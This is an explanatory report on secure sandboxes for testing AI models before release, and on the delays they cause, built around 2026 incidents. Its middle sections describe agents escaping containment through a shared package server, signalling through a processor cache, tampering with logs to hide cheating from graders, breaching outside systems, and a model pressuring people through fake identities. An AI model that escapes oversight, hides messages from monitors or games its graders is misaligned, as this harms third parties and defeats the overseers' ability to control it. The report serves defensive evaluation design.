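# Secure Sandboxes for Testing AI Models Before Release, and the Delays They Cause

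## What a secure evaluation sandbox is and when it is used

A secure evaluation sandbox is a closed computer environment in which testers run an AI model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Unlike an ordinary test machine, it prevents the model's actions from reaching systems, people or data outside. It also records what happens, so that someone other than the tester can check the result later.

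Most of the models in question are large language models, which learn to predict and produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. What they learn is stored in the weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A model that only answers questions can do little damage in a test. But developers also run models as agents. A program called a scaffold turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, then feeds back the result and lets the model choose its next step. An agent can cause harm while people are still testing whether it is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped the company's isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping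 models show why*.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. During training, a model first learns from text and later through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, often with tools, and each success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Reinforcement learning already involves an agent running code, so the developer needs a sandbox well before it has a finished model to test. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no live internet access. It relies heavily on sandboxing during training because it cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended.

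Engineers save and test checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. The testers are mostly the developer's own staff. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described much of the testing as in-house work, done throughout development and no longer only as a final check before launch.

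Third-party evaluators, meaning testers who do not work for the developer, used to come in near the end. This is changing. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a reason: risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported in September that OpenAI had promised such access without naming a partner or setting terms, and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would embed evaluators from the consultancy Accenture. Two months later OpenAI had agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists along with their tasks:

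- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs.
- Apollo Research will look for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Next comes internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model before public release or without one. This stage is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, says that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The model is then outside the sandbox, and problems that earlier tests missed can appear on real systems, though only the company's own people may know of them. A developer can also reverse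 this step. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew one unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved, improved the safeguards and gave it back to staff.

Outside testers may have an evaluation window, the time between receiving a model and its planned public release. In the United States, the White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The best-known government tester is probably the AI Security Institute, which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that it has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in funding. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the institute was the only government organisation outside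 the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute tests models and shares its findings with the developers, but it does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

Testing continues after release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year, recommends testing a released model again whenever its developer adds tools or allows customers to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Outsiders can also find a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards. Any of these changes can let the system do more than it could when it was tested, sometimes without any change to the weights.

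### Why testers ask for a version without safeguards

A public model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters may block what gets through. If a tester asks such a model to break into a computer, it will probably refuse. The tester then learns something about these safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model could have broken in.

The difference matters because safeguards can fail. The Indian Express describes a team at the institute that got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without its filters. Testers therefore need to measure both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards withstand attacks. To measure capability, they use a reduced-safeguard model, a version without the usual refusals and filters. Developers often call it "helpful-only".

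Removing safeguards is one part of elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute also lists better prompts, fine-tuning and better scaffolds among its methods, and it admitted at the time that its results were far below what a determined attacker might achieve. A poor result may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

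Elicitation affects release decisions because developers set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must have specified safeguards before the developer can proceed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. It reaches Critical if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and it must then have safeguards during development as well. If testers underestimate the model, the company may never notice that it has crossed a threshold.

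Testers learn the most from the version of a model that is also the most dangerous to lose control of, which is a large part of why such tests need a secure sandbox. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face, for example, were running without their guardrails.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a definition precise enough to check a real set-up against. They define a sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, watching it, stepping in and keeping evidence. They write it as a list of eight components:

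$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

The original example is a warehouse robot, but the same components fit a case closer to the models above. In this case, an agent has to repair an online shop's software, where a fault makes refunds a few pence wrong. The shop's programmers have a test suite, a collection of small automatic checks, one of which currently fails. The agent's job is to make every check pass.

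| Component | What it covers | In the repair test |
|---|---|---|
| $U$, system under test | Whatever is going to act | The model together with its scaffold and tools |
| $E$, environment | The world in which the system acts | A copy of the shop's code, the test suite, and a stand-in for the server from which programmers fetch libraries |
| $B$, boundary | The separation between the test and everything else | A virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with no route to the internet and no working passwords for real accounts |
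| $C$, controllable inputs | What the tester can vary | The fault, the wording of the request, the time allowed, a misleading instruction planted in the code |
| $M$, monitors | Measurement while the test runs | A log of every command, every file change and every attempted connection |
| $I$, interventions | Ways to step in | An automatic halt on any forbidden connection, and a stop button for the person on duty |
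| $A$, evidence artifacts | The record that remains | The logs, the altered code, and the exact versions of model, scaffold and test suite |
| $R$, residual risk | What the controls and the tests leave open | An undiscovered flaw in the virtual machine, and the kinds of fault that nobody tried |

If every check passes at the end, the agent may have corrected the refund calculation, or it may have deleted the check that failed. The score would be identical, and only the log of file changes separates the two cases. This is why the definition includes $M$ and $A$ as well as the walls. The record also has to be complete. In the robot example of Singh and colleagues, one missing calibration file can spoil an otherwise perfect set of force measurements. Losing track of which version of the test suite the repair agent faced would do similar damage.

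The system under test includes the scaffold because a result for a model with a good search tool may not hold for the same model without one.

The environment affects fidelity, or how closely the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. An agent may fail with a crude imitation of the library server when it would have succeeded with the real one. A crude imitation may also lead to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This can change how the model behaves, in which case the tester has measured little more than its behavior during tests.

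Residual risk is the least precisely defined of the eight. The paper's diagram shows it as whatever escapes across the boundary despite the controls, but the robot example also includes conditions the experimenters never tried. A leak can hurt someone immediately, whereas an untried condition does its harm after release, when people rely on a test that didn't cover it. Both belong in the record, preferably listed separately.

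### Benchmarks, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

People use several neighbouring terms almost interchangeably with "sandbox", and Singh and colleagues take some trouble to separate them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, such as two hundred repair jobs like the one above, each with its own checks. It lets testers compare models fairly on those jobs, but it does not isolate the model being tested. A tester can run the same benchmark in a sealed virtual machine or on a laptop with an open internet connection, and the scores will not show which setup was used.

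A cyber range is much closer to a sandbox. It is a contained mock network in which people or programs practise attack and defence while instruments record the exercise. Singh and colleagues count such security test environments among their five overlapping types of AI sandbox. A range is narrower than a sandbox because it always involves an attack on computers, whereas a sandbox can also be used to test the repair agent, which needs no attacker. In practice, several of these terms can apply to the same test. The AI Security Institute extensively uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. The collection of tasks works as a benchmark, the target as a very small range, and the closed environment around them as the sandbox.

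A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tries out a product for a limited period, supervised by an authority that sets the terms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one for financial firms, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. These sandboxes produce approvals, plans and reports. They do not require a technical barrier around the model, so a firm can truthfully say that its product "went through a sandbox" even if the product was never contained. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation.

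One definition of a sandbox is fairly broad and allows supervised trials in the real world. A secure evaluation sandbox is stricter and stays closed to the outside for the whole test.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than any of these models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. A program could encode information in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it loaded the machine while another program watched. Forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he judged that rule quite impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal.

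Lampson considered a program that might be dishonest but was not clever. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered one that might be both. They asked how to test an artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human ability in all areas) when nobody knows its abilities or motives. Keeping information in was no longer sufficient. The container also had to protect the logs from tampering by the system, so that researchers saw the actual computation. They expected that a system that knew it was being tested would probably want to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested for. They also noted that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), treated containment as a tool for testing and development, not a long-term solution to AI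 safety. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI likewise concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

A sandbox for testing a model that is nearly ready for release must contain a model whose abilities are unknown, protect its weights from theft, and resemble real use closely enough for the results to be meaningful. Ideally, it would also be architecture-agnostic, working unchanged for models with different internal designs because it depends only on their inputs and outputs.

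Some developers now use evaluation results in safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A release gate goes further and forbids release until stated results or safeguards are in place. Any such rule can produce a false pass, which allows the release of a model the developer should have held, or a false hold, which blocks a model that could have been released safely.

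How much does a delay harm the developer and the people who would have used the model, and how much safer does it make them?

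## Keeping the model's actions inside the test

Containment comes first, because nobody can sensibly weigh those harms and benefits while the tests themselves do damage. It means that nothing a model does in a test reaches anything outside the test. The outside includes a file server in the same building and another copy of the same model working on a different task. If two copies can exchange information, neither is taking the test that the tester designed.

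A sandbox must at least withstand accidents. The agent repairing the online shop might run a clumsy command that deletes files, which does real harm if they belong to a real shop. Testers can also misconfigure the sandbox, for example by leaving a connection open or a working password in a folder, and a model needs little or no skill to get out through such a mistake. The hardest model to contain is a capable one that keeps trying other ways to complete its task when the obvious one fails. Escape need not be its goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still trying to pass a test.

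A persistent agent searches the sandbox's boundary for as long as the testers let it run, whereas an accident hits it once, more or less at random. The agent may also combine several flaws that look harmless alone. This also makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents may find and exploit a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfectly configured environment.

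### Tooling, host and network

Britain's AI Security Institute gives away the software it uses to build its sandboxes. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the institute, classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network.

The tooling axis restricts which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. A repair agent without an email tool, for example, cannot email the shop's customers. Restricting tools takes little work to set up and check, but it is much less effective once the agent may run any code, since the agent can then write the missing tool itself. Many tests of dangerous skills are pointless without code execution, so testers usually need the other two axes as well.

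The host axis concerns whether the code can break out of its enclosure and take over the machine it runs on. A container, the usual lightweight enclosure, shares the core of its operating system with everything else on the computer, so one flaw in that core can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system and gives the code fewer ways to break out. The toolkit supports both, and the institute recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests.

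The network axis controls what the model can reach beyond its own machine, including the internet. An agent inside a flawless virtual machine can still attack a website if there is a route to it. Blocking network connections also limits what an agent can reach after it has taken over its host.

The toolkit also keeps its control program, Inspect, outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and receives the result. Nothing should happen inside unless Inspect started it. The weak point is the returned results, because the agent may have tampered with the sandbox they come from, and the institute expects that agents might one day use them to attack Inspect.

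When the institute released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. It was still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes, work that seemed more urgent after the breaches of July 2026.

### What OpenAI has required since August

OpenAI already had controls on all three axes when its agents got out. In August it published stricter ones in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the technical report on the breach gives the details. OpenAI designed the new controls on the assumption that any one part can fail. High-risk code from a model must run in a virtual machine. Two separate layers restrict that machine's network access, one in the sandbox and one in the cluster, the group of linked computers it belongs to. OpenAI says it aims to ensure that breaking into one workload or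 supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks.

The important word is "separate". Suppose that the first layer fails during a test with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$. If the failures are independent, an agent gets through both with probability

$$P = p_1 p_2$$

If two layers each had a one in a hundred chance of failing, to use an invented figure, and failed independently, the chance of both failing would be one in ten thousand. But if both depended on the same administrator password, a single theft would defeat both, and the chance would rise to about one in a hundred. A reviewer therefore has to check what the layers have in common, as well as how many there are.

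Sandboxes most often have shared services in common. A server that supplies software to hundreds of sandboxes provides a route into each of them. OpenAI has removed the vulnerable services, and it isolates, restricts or replaces those that the sandboxes can still reach. It also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. Astra is an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might reach its Critical threshold for hacking.

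The August rules still allowed some lower-risk research to fetch live web pages, case by case. In October OpenAI announced that it had cut off the live internet altogether for its most capable models in training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The models now use what OpenAI calls an offline world, a collection of saved and indexed web pages in which they can search, browse and practise using applications. Stored copies are safer than a filtered live connection because even a request to read a live page sends out an address, which can carry a message. OpenAI found agents leaving notes for one another this way. However, the offline world is somewhat less realistic than the live web.

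The last requirement is continuous attack testing of the boundary. OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its most skilled hacking models, look for weaknesses in the research environment. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and possible to hide from the monitors. That statement does not rule out routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would detect, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists "novel paths to the internet" among the discoveries.

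The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found previously unknown software flaws. They signalled to each other through a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, by changing its contents and timing how long data took to load. Lampson had described a similar signal in 1973. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences, and such attacks are now part of the safety case it requires before training or testing its most capable models.

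OpenAI tests the sandbox's boundary by having its strongest existing models attack it, but the boundary has to contain the next model. More attack testing cannot remove this difficulty. OpenAI could have the new model attack its own sandbox, but to do that safely, OpenAI would already need to be able to contain the model.

When OpenAI described its whole process from training to release in November, IT之家 listed restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries as successive layers around a model in training.

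### The July breach and the shared package server

The breach centred on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software packages from a server running a program called Artifactory. That server could reach the internet to download the packages. Many sandboxes used it, all with the same login.

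The trouble began two months earlier, during training. An agent whose task needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether other agents had it. Others found the note and left their own, until agents were using the server as a message board. The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the first message |
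|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the package server | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; at about this time an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden access | 14 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | 54 |
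| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through the rebuilt server | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | 60 |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads to the full investigation | 68 |

Fifty-four days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full incident. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert, without knowing who was responsible.

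A lack of evidence does not easily explain the delay. One team saw the signs in late May, and the 27 June responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The record mostly supports the view that the new rules would have prevented the breach. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. Layered defences are meant to work this way, with the network boundary holding when the host boundary fails. The agent then got out through the package server, which was outside both boundaries.

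The evidence also suggests that removing a shared service is safer than repairing it. After the Artifactory server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known hole and withdrew the shared login. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents found another way through it to the internet. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately investigated the models' behaviour.

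### Tasks that nobody has solved

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, about 22% of the set. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to turn up there than one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

That is about 47 times as likely per task. Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible, as the test's creators had suspected, but the agents rarely gave up on them. The agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its customers get, to see the most the models could do. Drawing out a model's full abilities therefore makes it harder to keep its actions inside the test.

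The earliest episodes fit the same pattern. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on the web. It couldn't open them because its sandbox had no internet access, and after searching for another solution for a long time, it tried to break into the package server. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by closing the network. A developer that moves its tests offline has to check whether each task needs anything the agent can no longer reach. Otherwise, a stronger boundary will give agents more reasons to attack it.

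Days before the worst of the break-in, most of the agents had already got the hidden text by cheating. Many carried on because the published version of ExploitGym also checks how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

Models therefore need a permitted way to give up on a task. OpenAI is now rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Doing the same in a test of dangerous capabilities is awkward, because a model that can stop without penalty may give up on a task it would have solved with more effort, and the testers would then underestimate it. Testers can address this by recording giving up separately from failing and including a few tasks known to be impossible. If a model gives up on those but keeps working on hard tasks with known solutions,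 the option to give up is probably not lowering its results much.

Better instructions would also help. In early experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and scaffold of a public product. Testers could keep some of those instructions even when they remove refusals and filters. But if a model would otherwise make many attempts, one hundredth of them may still include one that works, so instructions make containment easier but don't guarantee it.

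### Open connections and wrong settings

In a test at the AI Security Institute later that month, the agents had an internet connection from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way online. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), the institute had switched on live access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that block hacking requests. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what they could and could not do on the open internet. The institute regards this omission as a possible cause of what followed.

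The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

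In a more troubling case, the institute said that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website (2026). Those people were not part of any test and had not agreed to be.

Because the network was open, only an instruction kept the agents from reaching other people's computers. An instruction is a weak barrier against a persistent agent, and this one had a gap. A set-up like this is not strictly a secure evaluation sandbox, however good its virtual machines are. If the connection was mainly meant to let agents fetch tools, a stored collection of tools would probably have preserved much of the realism.

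At Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, testers told the models they had no internet access, but a wrong setting accidentally gave them access. The fictional target in one task happened to have the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The attack needed no sophisticated technique. Irregular later told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment.

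Several developers had similar incidents that summer. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the environment, according to the article on Lieu's website. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. ETV Bharat also lists Google among the affected companies.

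Many developers rely on the same few specialist firms for testing, so one firm's mistake can affect several of them. The remedies are fairly simple. Before each run, an automatic check can try to reach outside systems from within the sandbox and cancel the run if it connects. Testers can give fictional targets names with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register a real site under them. Testers should also check that what they tell the model about its surroundings is true, because a model wrongly told that it has no internet access is less likely to hold back from attacking whatever it finds.

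OpenAI's redesigned environment also had a wrong setting. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI found out quickly enough to act, and it halted training of its most capable models for the rest of the month. OpenAI says another model, which was monitoring the one in training, caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

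### Noticing a breach and stopping it

If boundaries will sometimes fail, testers also need to notice a failure quickly and stop the model. OpenAI was already monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in much of its other work, but not in the tests that led to the breach.

Since August, OpenAI has required them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. Monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short unit of text a model produces at each step). Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

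OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the on-call staff didn't think they had a reason to stop the test, but under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue. This is probably the most valuable change of all, and it requires almost no extra resources.

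Two half-hours may still be too long. On 11 July, working credentials appeared on the message board only 29 minutes after an agent uploaded the file that breached Hugging Face's production systems. An alert when the credentials appeared would have come too late to prevent the theft. The monitors have to catch earlier, less dramatic signs, such as an agent probing its network or leaving notes where it shouldn't.

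OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it isn't a fair test, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and the next breach may look different. Detection looked worse in the AI Security Institute's July test, where staff didn't have the benefit of hindsight. They noticed the activity only on the fourth day, when security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and then contained it within about an hour.

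Monitoring also depends on records that the agent cannot change. Some of OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors actually use.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November for stopping research jobs that run models. Every job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. To stop the job, a person or a monitor cancels its number through Control Room, and output ends within 35 seconds. The stop isn't immediate because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

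OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because thousands of research programs change too often for each to have a dependable off switch. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most capable models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

Stopping a run takes at most 35 seconds, so nearly all the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI has automated the decision to stop in the clearest case, when monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). People still have to judge ambiguous behaviour. A system that stopped every doubtful run would interrupt a great deal of legitimate testing, because a hacking test consists largely of behaviour that would be alarming anywhere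 else.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it), though the figure varies widely between workloads. At 20%, a tester with a fixed compute budget has $1/1.2$, or about 83%, left for the test itself. That means roughly one sixth fewer attempts, or less reasoning in each one, which may weaken elicitation. The overhead seems reasonable for tests of reduced-safeguard models. The July agents went on for weeks in part because nobody was running this kind of monitoring.

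### Whether to disconnect the machines completely

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that almost every one of his posts drew five to ten comments asking why AI companies don't just unplug their models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He thought the comments showed how little the public understood about training. Training requires many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which the models learn.

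Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related objection that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to the data centres, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

A month after the engineer's post, OpenAI announced that it was training its most capable models offline. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newer models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier. OpenAI used software and network controls to cut its models off from the live web. It did not physically disconnect the data centres, the step Adler considered so expensive, so its move does not show that the objections were excuses. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, complete isolation remains unfeasible because some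 monitoring and testing need outside connections. Even sending an alert to an engineer at home requires one.

OpenAI's decision undermines the idea that models need the live internet to learn. The company now says that they don't, and that most testing doesn't require it either.

Physical disconnection would still have an advantage over the present arrangement, because it would leave no outside connection to misconfigure. The escape of 20 September went through the sort of setting that people get wrong. But agents on a disconnected network could still have exchanged messages through the package server and attacked OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters.

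The cost argument is also much stronger for training than for a short test. Training involves thousands of people who keep changing things. A test of one model's hacking skills has a fixed set of tasks and a small staff, who could plausibly work on site for a few weeks with stored copies of tools and web pages. Setting aside the machines that run a frontier model is still expensive, and staff would have to bring in every software update by hand. But that may well be worth it for a reduced-safeguard model whose abilities nobody yet knows.

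## One environment for models of any architecture

A room of disconnected machines is expensive to set up, so testers will want to use it for more than one model. Developers keep changing the internal design, or architecture, of their models, and an outside tester may not know the architecture of the model it receives. A sandbox that works with any architecture would serve all these models without being changed. Much of what a sandbox does can work this way, but some of the most useful monitoring depends on the architecture.

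### What the term requires

A test proceeds in turns. At each turn the environment provides an observation, such as the contents of a file or a camera image, and the model answers with an action, such as a command or a movement. If $o_t$ is the observation at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, the history before the model acts is

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

From the outside, a model is a function $\pi$ that takes this history and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a similar function $E$, which takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. For a test of $T$ turns with a fixed first observation, the probability of any particular log is

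$$P(\text{log}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The formula does not depend on how the model computes $\pi$. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could compute it, as could another kind of network or a person at a keyboard. Two systems with the same $\pi$ produce any given log with the same probability, so any score that testers calculate from the logs will be the same for both, apart from random variation.

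A real sandbox has to meet three conditions before the formula describes it:

- The environment uses only the model's actions. A scoring program that also reads the model's reasoning works only for models with readable reasoning.
- The history is complete. A model with notes from an earlier session is responding to something outside $h_t$, so testers must erase the notes or add the earlier session to the log.
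- The model affects the world only through its actions. Signals through a processor's cache, like those OpenAI's attack-testing agents sent, break this condition because they appear nowhere in the log.

Containment is more demanding because the boundary must hold for every sequence of actions the interface allows, including those no current model would find. Such a boundary would contain a model of any architecture. But nobody can check every sequence, so testers have to rely on attack testing, and a more skilled model of any architecture could still escape a boundary that passed those tests.

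### How Inspect separates the model from the sandbox

Inspect, the control program that the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away, comes close to this design for language models. AISI's *Extensions* describes one interface for models and another for sandboxes. A test runs as follows:

1. Inspect passes the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools, to a function named `generate`. Each developer's models have their own version of `generate`, an adapter that converts the request into that developer's format and converts the reply back.
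2. If the reply contains a tool call, an approver (a person or a program) can allow the call, change it, reject it or refer it to another approver.
3. The tool asks the sandbox to do the work, using three basic operations: run a command, write a file and read a file.
4. Inspect adds the result to the conversation and calls `generate` again. This loop, which AISI's *Agents API* sets out, ends when the model stops calling tools. A scorer then marks the result.

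To test a model from a new developer, someone only has to write a new adapter. The sandbox is just as easy to replace. AISI's *Sandboxing* lists eight types, including containers and full virtual machines, and a tool's code can stay the same because each type offers the same basic operations. Inspect can also run with a person instead of a model, using an option in AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* that gives the person the agent's instructions and sandbox.

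Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, tested 18 language models from seven developers in this way. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the general tests of agent skills all used one Inspect scaffold, with a limit of 75 messages and a separate container for each task. The smallest and largest models differed considerably in design. The smallest had 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), while the largest had 685 billion but used only 37 billion at a time. But all 18 models read and wrote text, so the tests provide little evidence about systems that don't.

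When testers can easily swap one sandbox for another, they can also lose protection without noticing. One of Inspect's eight sandbox types, `local`, provides no isolation. With Docker, the usual container software, Inspect blocks network access by default, but a tester's custom settings replace that default and may leave Docker's own in place, which allows outgoing internet connections. METR built its testing platform on Inspect and guards against a similar mistake. METR's *Hardening high risk evals* explains that the platform rejects any task configured for internet access if the settings for its group of tests don't allow it.

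Testers also have to check where a tool's code runs. Inspect runs it in its own process, outside the sandbox, and only what the code explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside. If a tool fetches a web page directly, the request goes out from the tester's machine, even if the container blocks network access.

### One task for three systems

One possible test simulates a warehouse with twelve parcels on a shelf, three of which have damaged labels. The system under test has ten minutes of simulated time to put those three in the returns bin, and it must leave the other nine where they are. The simulator runs in a virtual machine with no internet access, logs every action, and calculates the score from where the parcels end up.

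| Part of the test | Text model with readable reasoning | Text model with unreadable reasoning | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and scoring | Three parcels in the bin, nine untouched | Same | Same |
| Boundary | Virtual machine with no internet | Same | Same in simulation; a real arm also needs guards and a separate emergency stop |
| Action log | Every tool call | Same | Every motor command and its time |
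| Input and output | Text in, tool calls out | Same, with encrypted reasoning to store and return where the developer supplies it | Camera images in, motor commands out |
| Timing | The simulated clock waits | Same | The clock keeps running |
| Memory between sessions | Erase saved notes | Erase saved notes and stored reasoning | Reset the controller's internal state |
| Hardware | The developer's servers, or the tester's own if the weights are available | Same | The robot's own computer |

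The text model receives a written list of the parcels, their positions and the state of their labels. It reasons in words, then calls a tool such as `move(parcel 7, returns bin)`. If parcel 7 is the wrong one, the reasoning may show whether the model misread the list or misunderstood the instruction, but the scoring doesn't use the reasoning.

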